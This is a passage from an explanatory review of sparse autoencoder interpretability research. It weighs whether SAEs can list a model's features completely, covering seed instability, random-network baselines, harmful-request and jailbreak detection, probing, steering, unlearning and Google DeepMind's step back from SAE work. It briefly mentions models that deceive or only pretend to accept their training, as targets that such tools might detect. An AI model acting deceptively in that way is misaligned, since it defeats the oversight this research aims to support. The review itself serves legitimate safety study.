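Some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. A blue square then activates one latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, much as it favours absorption, even though the model uses only six features.

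Learning combinations also makes the list much longer. Four properties with ten values each need 40 latents if the SAE keeps them separate and 10,000 if it learns every combination. If the training text contained no green triangles, nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a latent for them. An inspector might then wrongly conclude that the model couldn't represent green triangles.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

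To see whether real latents are combinations like these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

The latent for Albert Einstein came apart into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. In symbols, with $d$ for the latent's direction, $m_i$ for the directions of the six meta-latents and $a_i$ for their strengths:

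$$d_{\text{Einstein}} = a_1 m_1 + a_2 m_2 + \dots + a_6 m_6 + e$$

The last term, $e$, is the part of the latent that the meta-SAE does not reconstruct. A latent for rugby similarly split into sport, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the latents in large dictionaries are partly combinations of those in small ones.

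The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, leaving 45 percent in the remainder $e$. If that average held for Einstein, and the six parts were equally strong and at right angles, each part would have a length of about 0.3 and the remainder a length of about 0.67. The remainder would then be the largest piece of the Einstein latent, and it would hold something the labelled parts don't capture, perhaps something specific to Einstein. So the experiment is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist. They also studied only two models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to Anthropic's largest.

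Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and the features an inspector sees depend on that choice. A larger dictionary might have a latent for lying to a customer, while a smaller one has only latents for customers and for false statements. An inspector can't tell from the activations which list to use.

### The same data, a different start

Training an SAE begins with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If an SAE discovers the model's own features, changing the seed shouldn't much change which features it finds. In 2022, Conjecture hoped that agreement between two dictionaries would indicate that both were large enough.

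Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with enumeration explicitly in mind. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Since latents come in no particular order, they paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

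Only 42 percent of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. In another pair, trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents each, 30 percent were shared. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in no other, so pooling all nine dictionaries would give a list more than three times as long as any one of them. If each run drew at random from a fixed pool of features, an overlap of 42 percent between dictionaries of this size would imply a pool of about 78,000 features, and a few more runs would find nearly all of them. The chance that eight further runs all miss a given latent would then be $0.58^8$, or about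 1 percent, rather than the observed 35 percent. Some latents evidently turn up in nearly every run and others almost never.

Agreement also fell as the dictionaries grew, contrary to what Conjecture had hoped. Longer training and older SAE designs improved it. Earlier studies found that more than 90 percent of latents in GPT-2 were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the standard ReLU design instead of TopK. Seed dependence therefore varies a lot with the method, and a method that finds the same latents with every seed could still be wrong.

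The results of a larger study are more reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. However, their dictionaries were smaller and their test was looser, since it compared only the decoder directions.

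The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on about 0.18 percent of tokens, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and more often represented word fragments or punctuation. The researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to explain most of what a model does, but it relies on averages over ordinary text, which could hide a rare, dangerous feature.

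### Circles and curves

SAEs trained with different seeds may differ partly because the model stores some things as curves, while an SAE's dictionary contains only straight directions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:59 lies next to midnight, and an SAE uses three latents for it, with directions 120 degrees apart. The latents respond most strongly at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.

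If the text mentions all times equally often, rotating the three directions by 60 degrees gives a dictionary with the same reconstruction error and the same penalty. Its latents respond most strongly to 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's definition the SAEs share none of these latents. Both lists are correct, but the times they pick out have no special role in the model.

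*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) examines how SAE latents in GPT-2 represent the days of the week. Leask and colleagues describe the result as a cluster of latents that together trace out a cycle. An inspector with seven accurate labels, one for each day, would not learn from them that the days form a circle, or that the model might work out "three days after Friday" by moving around it.

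In 2026, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* described how SAEs deal with such shapes more generally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, and found three outcomes:

- In "shattering", each point on the shape gets its own latent.
- In "compact capture", a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape.
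- In "dilution", a moderate number of latents each cover a region, and the regions partly overlap.

Real language models showed dilution. Latents for cold weather and extreme heat covered opposite ends of a curve representing temperature. Each label was accurate, but someone reading them separately would miss the curve. To recover it, Goodfire grouped latents by how their activity depended on one another and examined the space each group spanned. It found several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire is developing its own replacement for this procedure and has a stake in the shortcomings of ordinary SAEs, but it still considers ordinary SAEs useful for breaking down activations.

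Gerasimov and colleagues' results from 96 dictionaries are consistent with this. The unstable latents differed from run to run but filled much the same region of activation space. Different seeds seemed to produce different axes within a shared region, as in the clock example. But the region was large, with an effective number of dimensions roughly three-fifths of the total, compared with four-fifths for the stable latents, so knowing the region tells us little about what the model does inside it.

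### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A clear label for a latent doesn't prove that the model learned the corresponding feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks with random weights, which have no learned features.

The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as trained and after randomizing them in several ways, some of which kept the trained word embeddings. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and had to determine whether the marks matched the label. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the randomized networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

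Much of the structure that makes accurate labels possible is already in the text. A network with random weights still gives the word "detonator" the same starting vector every time, and its layers preserve some trace of that vector. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word, and the latent's label will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the label scores fell almost to chance, even in a trained model.

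Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, while latents in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. Other researchers had also found that labels scored better in a trained one-layer model than in a random one, and that SAEs extracted much more structure from models trained on chess than from random ones.

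The experiment does rule out using a high average label score to certify a list of features. An inspector who found the "detonator" latent in a random network would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned anything about explosives. A better test is to change a latent and observe the effect on the model's output, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

### SAEs with random parts

Even tests that change the output may not be strict enough. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. One version has fixed decoder directions, and another has fixed encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or higher.

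The researchers trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for one layer of Gemma, with 160 latents active per token. For each test, it shows the best result among the random versions. To test causal editing, they replaced some latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

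| Test | Ordinary SAE | Best random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are small, but in 30 comparisons across different layers and models, the ordinary SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in explaining variance every time, in detecting concepts 21 times, and in causal editing 20 times.

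The soft-frozen version, which did best on several tests, is also not entirely random. By the paper's calculation, its directions have almost no chance of coming close to a particular true feature. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, is also free to learn. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of latents had label scores above 0.7. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to anything learned, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. An SAE evidently doesn't need accurate feature directions to do well on this test.

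The tests may be partly to blame. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The others also had problems with noise and with distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones. If a test barely separates better SAEs from worse ones, a near tie between an ordinary SAE and a partly random one is weak evidence either that the ordinary SAE learned nothing or that it found the model's own features.

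*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using artificial data whose true features are known. In its more realistic setting, some of the 3,200 features are active on one input in 16 and others on about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

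An SAE can rebuild so much from so few features because some features are much more common than others. In this setting, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Someone who saw only the explained variance could easily believe that the list of features was mostly complete.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, reported 9 percent recovery for SAEs in general and concluded that they don't reliably break down a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version includes TopK's better result and criticizes the tests instead, saying that it is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. But TopK's advantage offers little reassurance, because its random versions also performed nearly as well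 as the ordinary one on Gemma.

### Can a list be useful without being unique?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a practical way to divide up activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This advice is sensible for someone looking for a particular danger.

A claim that something is absent is harder to defend, but it may not need a unique list of features either. Both clock dictionaries span the same plane, so researchers could use either to remove everything the model represents about the time of day and check whether some behaviour changes. A safety claim could likewise be about a region of activation space, regardless of which latents the SAE uses to describe it. Researchers would still have to find every region that matters and understand how the model uses it. Goodfire's groups of latents are only an early step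 towards that.

Another possibility is to combine several lists. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This makes the list more repeatable by leaving out latents that few runs find, but an inspector looking for unknown dangers would want to see those too.

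Keeping every latent from every run would avoid that loss, but the list might never be finished. Paulo and Belrose plotted the share of latents unique to one SAE against the number of runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, each new run will add latents that no earlier run found.

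## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A list of features that is neither complete nor unique might still be useful for particular tasks. Researchers can also check their results on a task, for example by counting how many harmful requests a detector misses.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* that if SAEs are going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they "should enable us to do something new today". They therefore compared SAEs with well-built simpler methods on downstream tasks, meaning practical tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Even coming close to the simpler methods would have been encouraging, if the SAEs did so in a clearly different way.

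These comparisons test enumerative safety only indirectly. An SAE could be useful for many tasks and still miss features, so success wouldn't have shown that a complete list of a model's features was near. Repeated failure would be more informative, since a nearly complete list should include concepts that people often need. Researchers disagree about how much such failures prove.

### Harmful requests in disguise

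Google DeepMind's team chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, including those with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). The team read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions.

The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful and harmless requests from different public collections. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 examples from other sources. The training jailbreaks included role-play and a string of characters meant to confuse the model, while two other jailbreaks appeared only in the test set. Both sets also included harmless requests disguised as harmful ones. Some training examples asked only how many words a harmful text had, and some test examples asked the model to repeat such a text in capitals. A detector that had learned only to spot alarming words would misclassify these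 requests.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents should be less prone to this, and if those latents represent real concepts, it should still work when the wording changes.

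The linear probe generalized better than the probes built on autoencoder latents. It scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. The researchers then trained "k-sparse" probes, which use a small number $k$ of latents, up to 50. With five or more latents, these probes closed most of the gap, and with about 20 they fitted the training data. But they still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

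The original SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because their training data did not include the model's side of conversations. The researchers fine-tuned them on chat data and trained new ones on it from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the probe. In some cases, the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the probe's performance.

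Another experiment showed that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score barely changed in distribution, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. With the original SAE, the probe ranked about one pair of requests in twenty the wrong way round, compared with at most about one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. An average reconstruction error would not show that the lost information mattered for detecting harm.

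A simple classifier could detect harmful intent from the model's activations, but no single SAE latent captured it well. Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The model may not treat harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case even a perfect SAE might have no latent for it. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE learned it badly or missed some of its parts. In either case, someone looking for "harmful intent" in a list of labelled latents would have trouble finding it.

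Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to detect deceptive behaviour with SAE probes and found that linear probes did better.

### Early wins and stronger rivals

A single task could have been a poor match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

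SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The rivals were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on PCA components, nearest-neighbour matching, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. With plenty of data, Kantamneni and colleagues expected these to win, so they also created four conditions in which a good set of concepts should help:

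- Training data was scarce, with as few as two examples.
- One answer was much rarer than the other, down to 5 percent of the examples.
- Up to half of the training labels were wrong.
- The test data differed from the training data. For example, the researchers translated some of the text into another language.

To test whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods, the researchers used a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". They chose the best of the five other methods on validation data and measured its performance on test data, then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, including them did not improve average performance.

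The procedure isn't a fair way to choose between methods when the validation data is misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the tests with wrong labels and those with changed test data. The SAE probe did worse on average.

In one failure, a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic had found latents in larger models that responded to the same concept in many languages, but this one evidently represented something narrower than its label suggested.

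In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they tried harder to build a strong baseline, even though "we really wanted SAEs to win". For instance, SAE probes seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but this was because the researchers had compared the best test scores. When they had to choose a method from validation scores, as a real user would, they couldn't reliably tell when to use the SAE.

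In October 2024, Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting attempts to misuse biology. The classifier used the highest value each latent reached in a prompt. This makes sense when the evidence is spread over many words, because a latent for a dangerous topic needs to activate only once.

Anthropic's comparison treated the original activations in the same way, taking the highest value of each dimension across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues considered this a weak rival. A single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value says little about what the prompt contains. They built a better one, which learns which tokens to pay attention to as well as what to look for:

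$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{h_j \cdot q}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation for token $t$, $v$ is the learned direction that measures the property of interest, and $q$ determines the token's weight $a_t$.

On Kantamneni and colleagues' own tasks, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2 percent of the time. Using the highest latent values from the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could use the whole prompt too. This doesn't prove Anthropic's result wrong, because Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have Anthropic's dataset and acknowledge that it could be one of the few on which SAEs do better. Gallifant and colleagues had also reported an advantage for SAE probes on safety-related datasets, but their baselines used only one token.

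The sparse autoencoder designs introduced since 2023 did not clearly help. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight of them and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. Many of these designs aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity, but this did not reliably make the latents more useful.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the question, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and similar training and test data, and so may underestimate how well SAEs work in real applications. The concern is reasonable, but Kantamneni and colleagues did test wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. However, they introduced the label errors at random, and real labelling errors may follow patterns.

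### Using the labels

People who use an SAE as a list of a model's concepts would normally choose latents by their labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that works. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it took 500 concepts from the existing labels of the SAEs being tested, so the SAEs were supposed to contain every concept in the test.

A language model wrote passages with and without each concept, including difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense. One of the rivals was simply the difference between two averages:

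$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{+}$ and $\bar{h}_{-}$ are the average activations on examples with and without the concept, respectively. Projecting a new activation onto $w$ gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activation pushes the model towards the concept.

For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The table gives averages over the four layers, with dashes where Wu and colleagues did not test a method.

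| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference between 0.695 and 0.917 matters because someone inspecting the list would have to rely on the latents' labels. With labelled examples, researchers could usually find a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the one whose label named the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels for the SAEs' poor performance, because automated labelling often describes individual words and misses more abstract ideas. Even 0.917 is less impressive than it looks, since counting words did almost as well.

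The steering results are less one-sided. SAE latents did better than linear probes. Choosing a latent that detected the concept well did not improve steering. Prompting did best, but that comparison is a little unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that part of the problem was choosing the wrong latents. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how easy their latents were to explain with how well they steered the models. The rank correlation was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE that was easier to explain also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Choosing the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token raised steering scores by about 53 percent over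 the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. The latents with the clearest labels evidently don't always influence the model most, so an inspector can't examine only those.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They labelled latents by comparing each latent's activity with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. The SAEs then performed close to LoRA but still below prompting.

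This result makes SAEs look considerably better as tools for steering. It does less to show that they can produce a complete list of a model's features, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising latents and their method needs examples that people have already tagged for a concept.

### Removing knowledge and unwanted cues

If a list shows where a model keeps dangerous knowledge, developers might be able to remove that knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in every order of the four options, about 13.5 percent.

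The researchers studied one question closely, using a latent that responded to text about evolution and adaptation. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still chose the right answer with more than 99 percent confidence. It switched to a wrong answer only when they set the latent to a negative value, around −20, and it then got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong. Zeroing the latent had evidently not removed the knowledge, which presumably remained in other parts of the model.

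Changing ten or more latents together made one of the models fail many more of the questions. Farrell and colleagues compared this with RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous topics while leaving those on other topics alone. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method damaged answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but it increased the error on ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the methods of changing their latents would have to improve to compete with fine-tuning.

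Another experiment tested whether the latents' directions mattered by changing a random latent whenever a biology latent became active. In one model this was much less effective than changing the biology latent, but in the other it worked equally well. In that second model, the SAE may have detected biology content and triggered a general disruption, so the result doesn't show that the direction itself contained biological knowledge. Even a successful intervention leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of the approach.

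In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching off SAE latents was better than rival methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, when labelled data was scarce. *AxBench* describes the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival suppressed the patterns better without doing more harm elsewhere. However, Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat niche, because regular expressions are a simple concept of the kind that SAEs probably learn easily. SAEs are unlikely to learn a concept like deception as easily.

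SHIFT, a method from a 2024 paper on sparse feature circuits, deals with a harder problem. Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from professors by reading short biographies, but every nurse in its training data is a woman and every professor is a man. The classifier can label every training example correctly by learning gender instead of profession. A person using SHIFT looks through the latents the classifier relies on and switches off those that concern gender.

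Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, says that removing the gender cue without labelled data that separates gender from profession is more impressive than discovering it. An ordinary probe for gender would need such data. Marks knows of only one other technique that works under these conditions, and it too is arguably a form of interpretability.

Later, other researchers found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on more complicated cues, though he still thinks the argument for the method is sound. SHIFT would be most useful for something like deception, which has no convenient set of words to delete, but the biography experiment does not show that it works there.

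### Mistakes that nobody was looking for

While preparing its own experiment on harmful requests, Google DeepMind's team looked at the latents that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. The researchers then realised that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A detector trained on this data could have done well by checking for a question mark.

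They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from the correction of a problem that the SAE had exposed, and would presumably have done worse on new data without that correction. Smith and colleagues say that if they had used only linear probes and had not read the data themselves, they might never have noticed the problem.

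Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that mostly responded to punctuation scored 0.82. ChatGPT's passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a test of grammar, but its responses seemed to conflict with the official labels. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label 25 percent of the time. On those sentences, the latent matched the models' vote considerably better than logistic regression did.

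But simpler methods could find these problems too. Logistic regression picked out many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. To find the punctuation problem, the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The tokens that activated it most strongly were mainly punctuation.

SAEs were still quicker to use because other people had already trained and labelled them. They can also separate several cues, whereas an ordinary probe combines its cues into one score. Kantamneni and Engels think their simpler method would miss a false cue that ranked only second or third in importance, and they suggest judging SAEs by how many such problems researchers can find with them in a limited time.

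## Why did Google DeepMind step back, and does that count against the goal?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that their team at Google DeepMind was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research into understanding and improving SAEs. They wrote this in the same post that reported the team's experiment on harmful requests. The team would keep SAEs as one tool among others.

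The team no longer hoped that, with a little extra work, SAEs would make models easy to understand. But it did not consider them useless or want everyone else to stop working on them, and it was open to returning to them if it found an important and tractable direction or if others made real progress on the main problems. It was just as pessimistic about related techniques such as transcoders, which imitate what part of a model computes instead of rebuilding an activation. It guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs, since so much effort made most sense if they were going to transform the rest of interpretability.

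The team next planned to compare pairs of models to see what had changed between them, study model organisms of deception, and interpret "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. None of these projects requires a complete list of features.

### Reasons for the decision

The team called its own results on harmful requests "disheartening", but said those results alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, unlearning and steering. Some results were promising, such as those on removing concepts from image generators and forming hypotheses about labelled text, but clear improvements over good baselines were rare and mostly involved simple concepts.

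Smith and colleagues admitted they found it hard to decide how much any one result should count. SAEs might fail on a task only because it didn't suit them, and a success might not carry over to other tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. This argument is more persuasive than any single experiment, but it assumes that researchers had been looking at the right tasks.

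The team also worried about faults in the dictionaries, including absorption, low sensitivity and weak activations that nobody could explain. The same post describes another fault that matters for a complete list, which is that some latents are active on more than about 10 percent of tokens and often have no apparent meaning. The usual way of scoring a dictionary hides these latents because it averages over all latents and gives very common and very rare ones the same weight.

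Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents. Of these, 99,600 respond to one particular pair of words each, are active once in a million tokens and have perfect labels, with a score of 1. The other 400 are active on a fifth of all tokens, make no sense to anyone and score 0. The ordinary average is 0.996, which looks excellent. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its frequency $f_i$:

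$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The weighted score is about 0.001, because nearly all the activity comes from the 400 latents that nobody understands. In the real SAEs the team tested, latents that were active more often were generally harder to interpret.

A different training penalty removed most of the very common latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team couldn't rule out that training had merely split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. An inspector would know these latents were on the list but couldn't say what they contribute to much of the model's behaviour.

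The most direct challenge to enumerative safety is that a model may have no definite set of concepts to list, a possibility the post's experiments don't test. Smith and colleagues describe one approach to interpretability as assuming that there is a crisp, human-comprehensible truth about what a model is doing, and trying to recover it. For SAEs, that meant hoping the latents were the model's own "true concepts". The team thought current SAEs were far from finding these and was unsure whether they exist. If they don't, no improvement in SAEs will produce the definite list an inspector needs.

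The team's other aims could still be achievable. A decent approximation of a model's computation may be enough to debug a strange failure or to find out whether the model is only pretending to have accepted its training.

### What the harmful-request test could show

The researchers had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. When the sparse probes did badly, they suspected that the concept itself was part of the problem, along with flaws in the SAE. They also suggested that what counts as harmful may depend on the labeller's judgement, and that the dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favour the real ones.

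The Google DeepMind team guessed that several explanations were each partly right. Concepts that were missing from the SAE's dictionary or badly learned would be a reason to build better SAEs. The method would probably have a deeper problem if no short combination of concepts captures harmful intent. Only missing concepts concern completeness, and the experiment can't separate that explanation from the others.

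Marks, who works at Anthropic, went further in an exchange on X that he copied beneath the post. He argued that even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly, with nothing missing, probes built on a few latents might still not generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs.

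An invented example supports him. Suppose a request is harmful when the sum of 200 features is high, and that these features vary independently and by equal amounts. The SAE has an accurate latent for every one of them. A linear probe can read the whole sum, because a weighted sum of features can itself be read along a single direction. A probe restricted to $k = 20$ of the $n = 200$ latents sees only a tenth of the terms, and its correlation with the full sum is:

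$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{20}{200}} \approx 0.32$$

The list is complete, but the sparse probe still does badly. This would not reassure an inspector, who would find 200 accurate labels and no entry for harmful intent. So the experiment may be better evidence about whether people can recognise danger in a list than about whether the list is complete.

One reader of the post raised a different problem. The researchers had looked in the model for a human concept, harmful intent, but the model might use a slightly different one, which the reader called "schmarmful intent". A latent for the model's concept could then score worse than a linear probe trained on human labels, even though the latent describes the model better. The reader proposed predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people have labelled a request. That would be a fairer test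 for enumerative safety, which is supposed to predict a model's behaviour. But if the latent were labelled "harmful intent", an inspector who relied on that label would still be wrong in every case where the two concepts differ.

### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had described the early hopes for SAEs as finding things nobody expected, representing them crisply and, ideally, breaking the model down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding the unexpected, but he considered that a weaker claim, and his team had tested the others. He wrote that a complete and crisp breakdown "should have worked better".

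When Marks objected, Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications, the growing list of faults in SAEs, and successes that were mostly niche, contrived or limited to discovery, rather than because of the probing experiment alone. His team disagreed about how much the probing result should count. Nanda gave it some weight because the gap was large. He would have been happy with SAEs that came close to linear probes, but such a clear loss suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were bad or because harmful intent isn't a true concept.

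Marks accepted much of this but thought Nanda was blaming SAEs for some problems that belonged to interpretability as a whole. Rebuilding activations badly is a fault of SAEs, he argued, but if a simple method from outside interpretability can do the same job as an SAE, people have less need of interpretability in general. One of his examples was an auditing game at Anthropic, where searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Marks also counted linear probes as outside interpretability when people use them only as classifiers, without studying the directions they learn.

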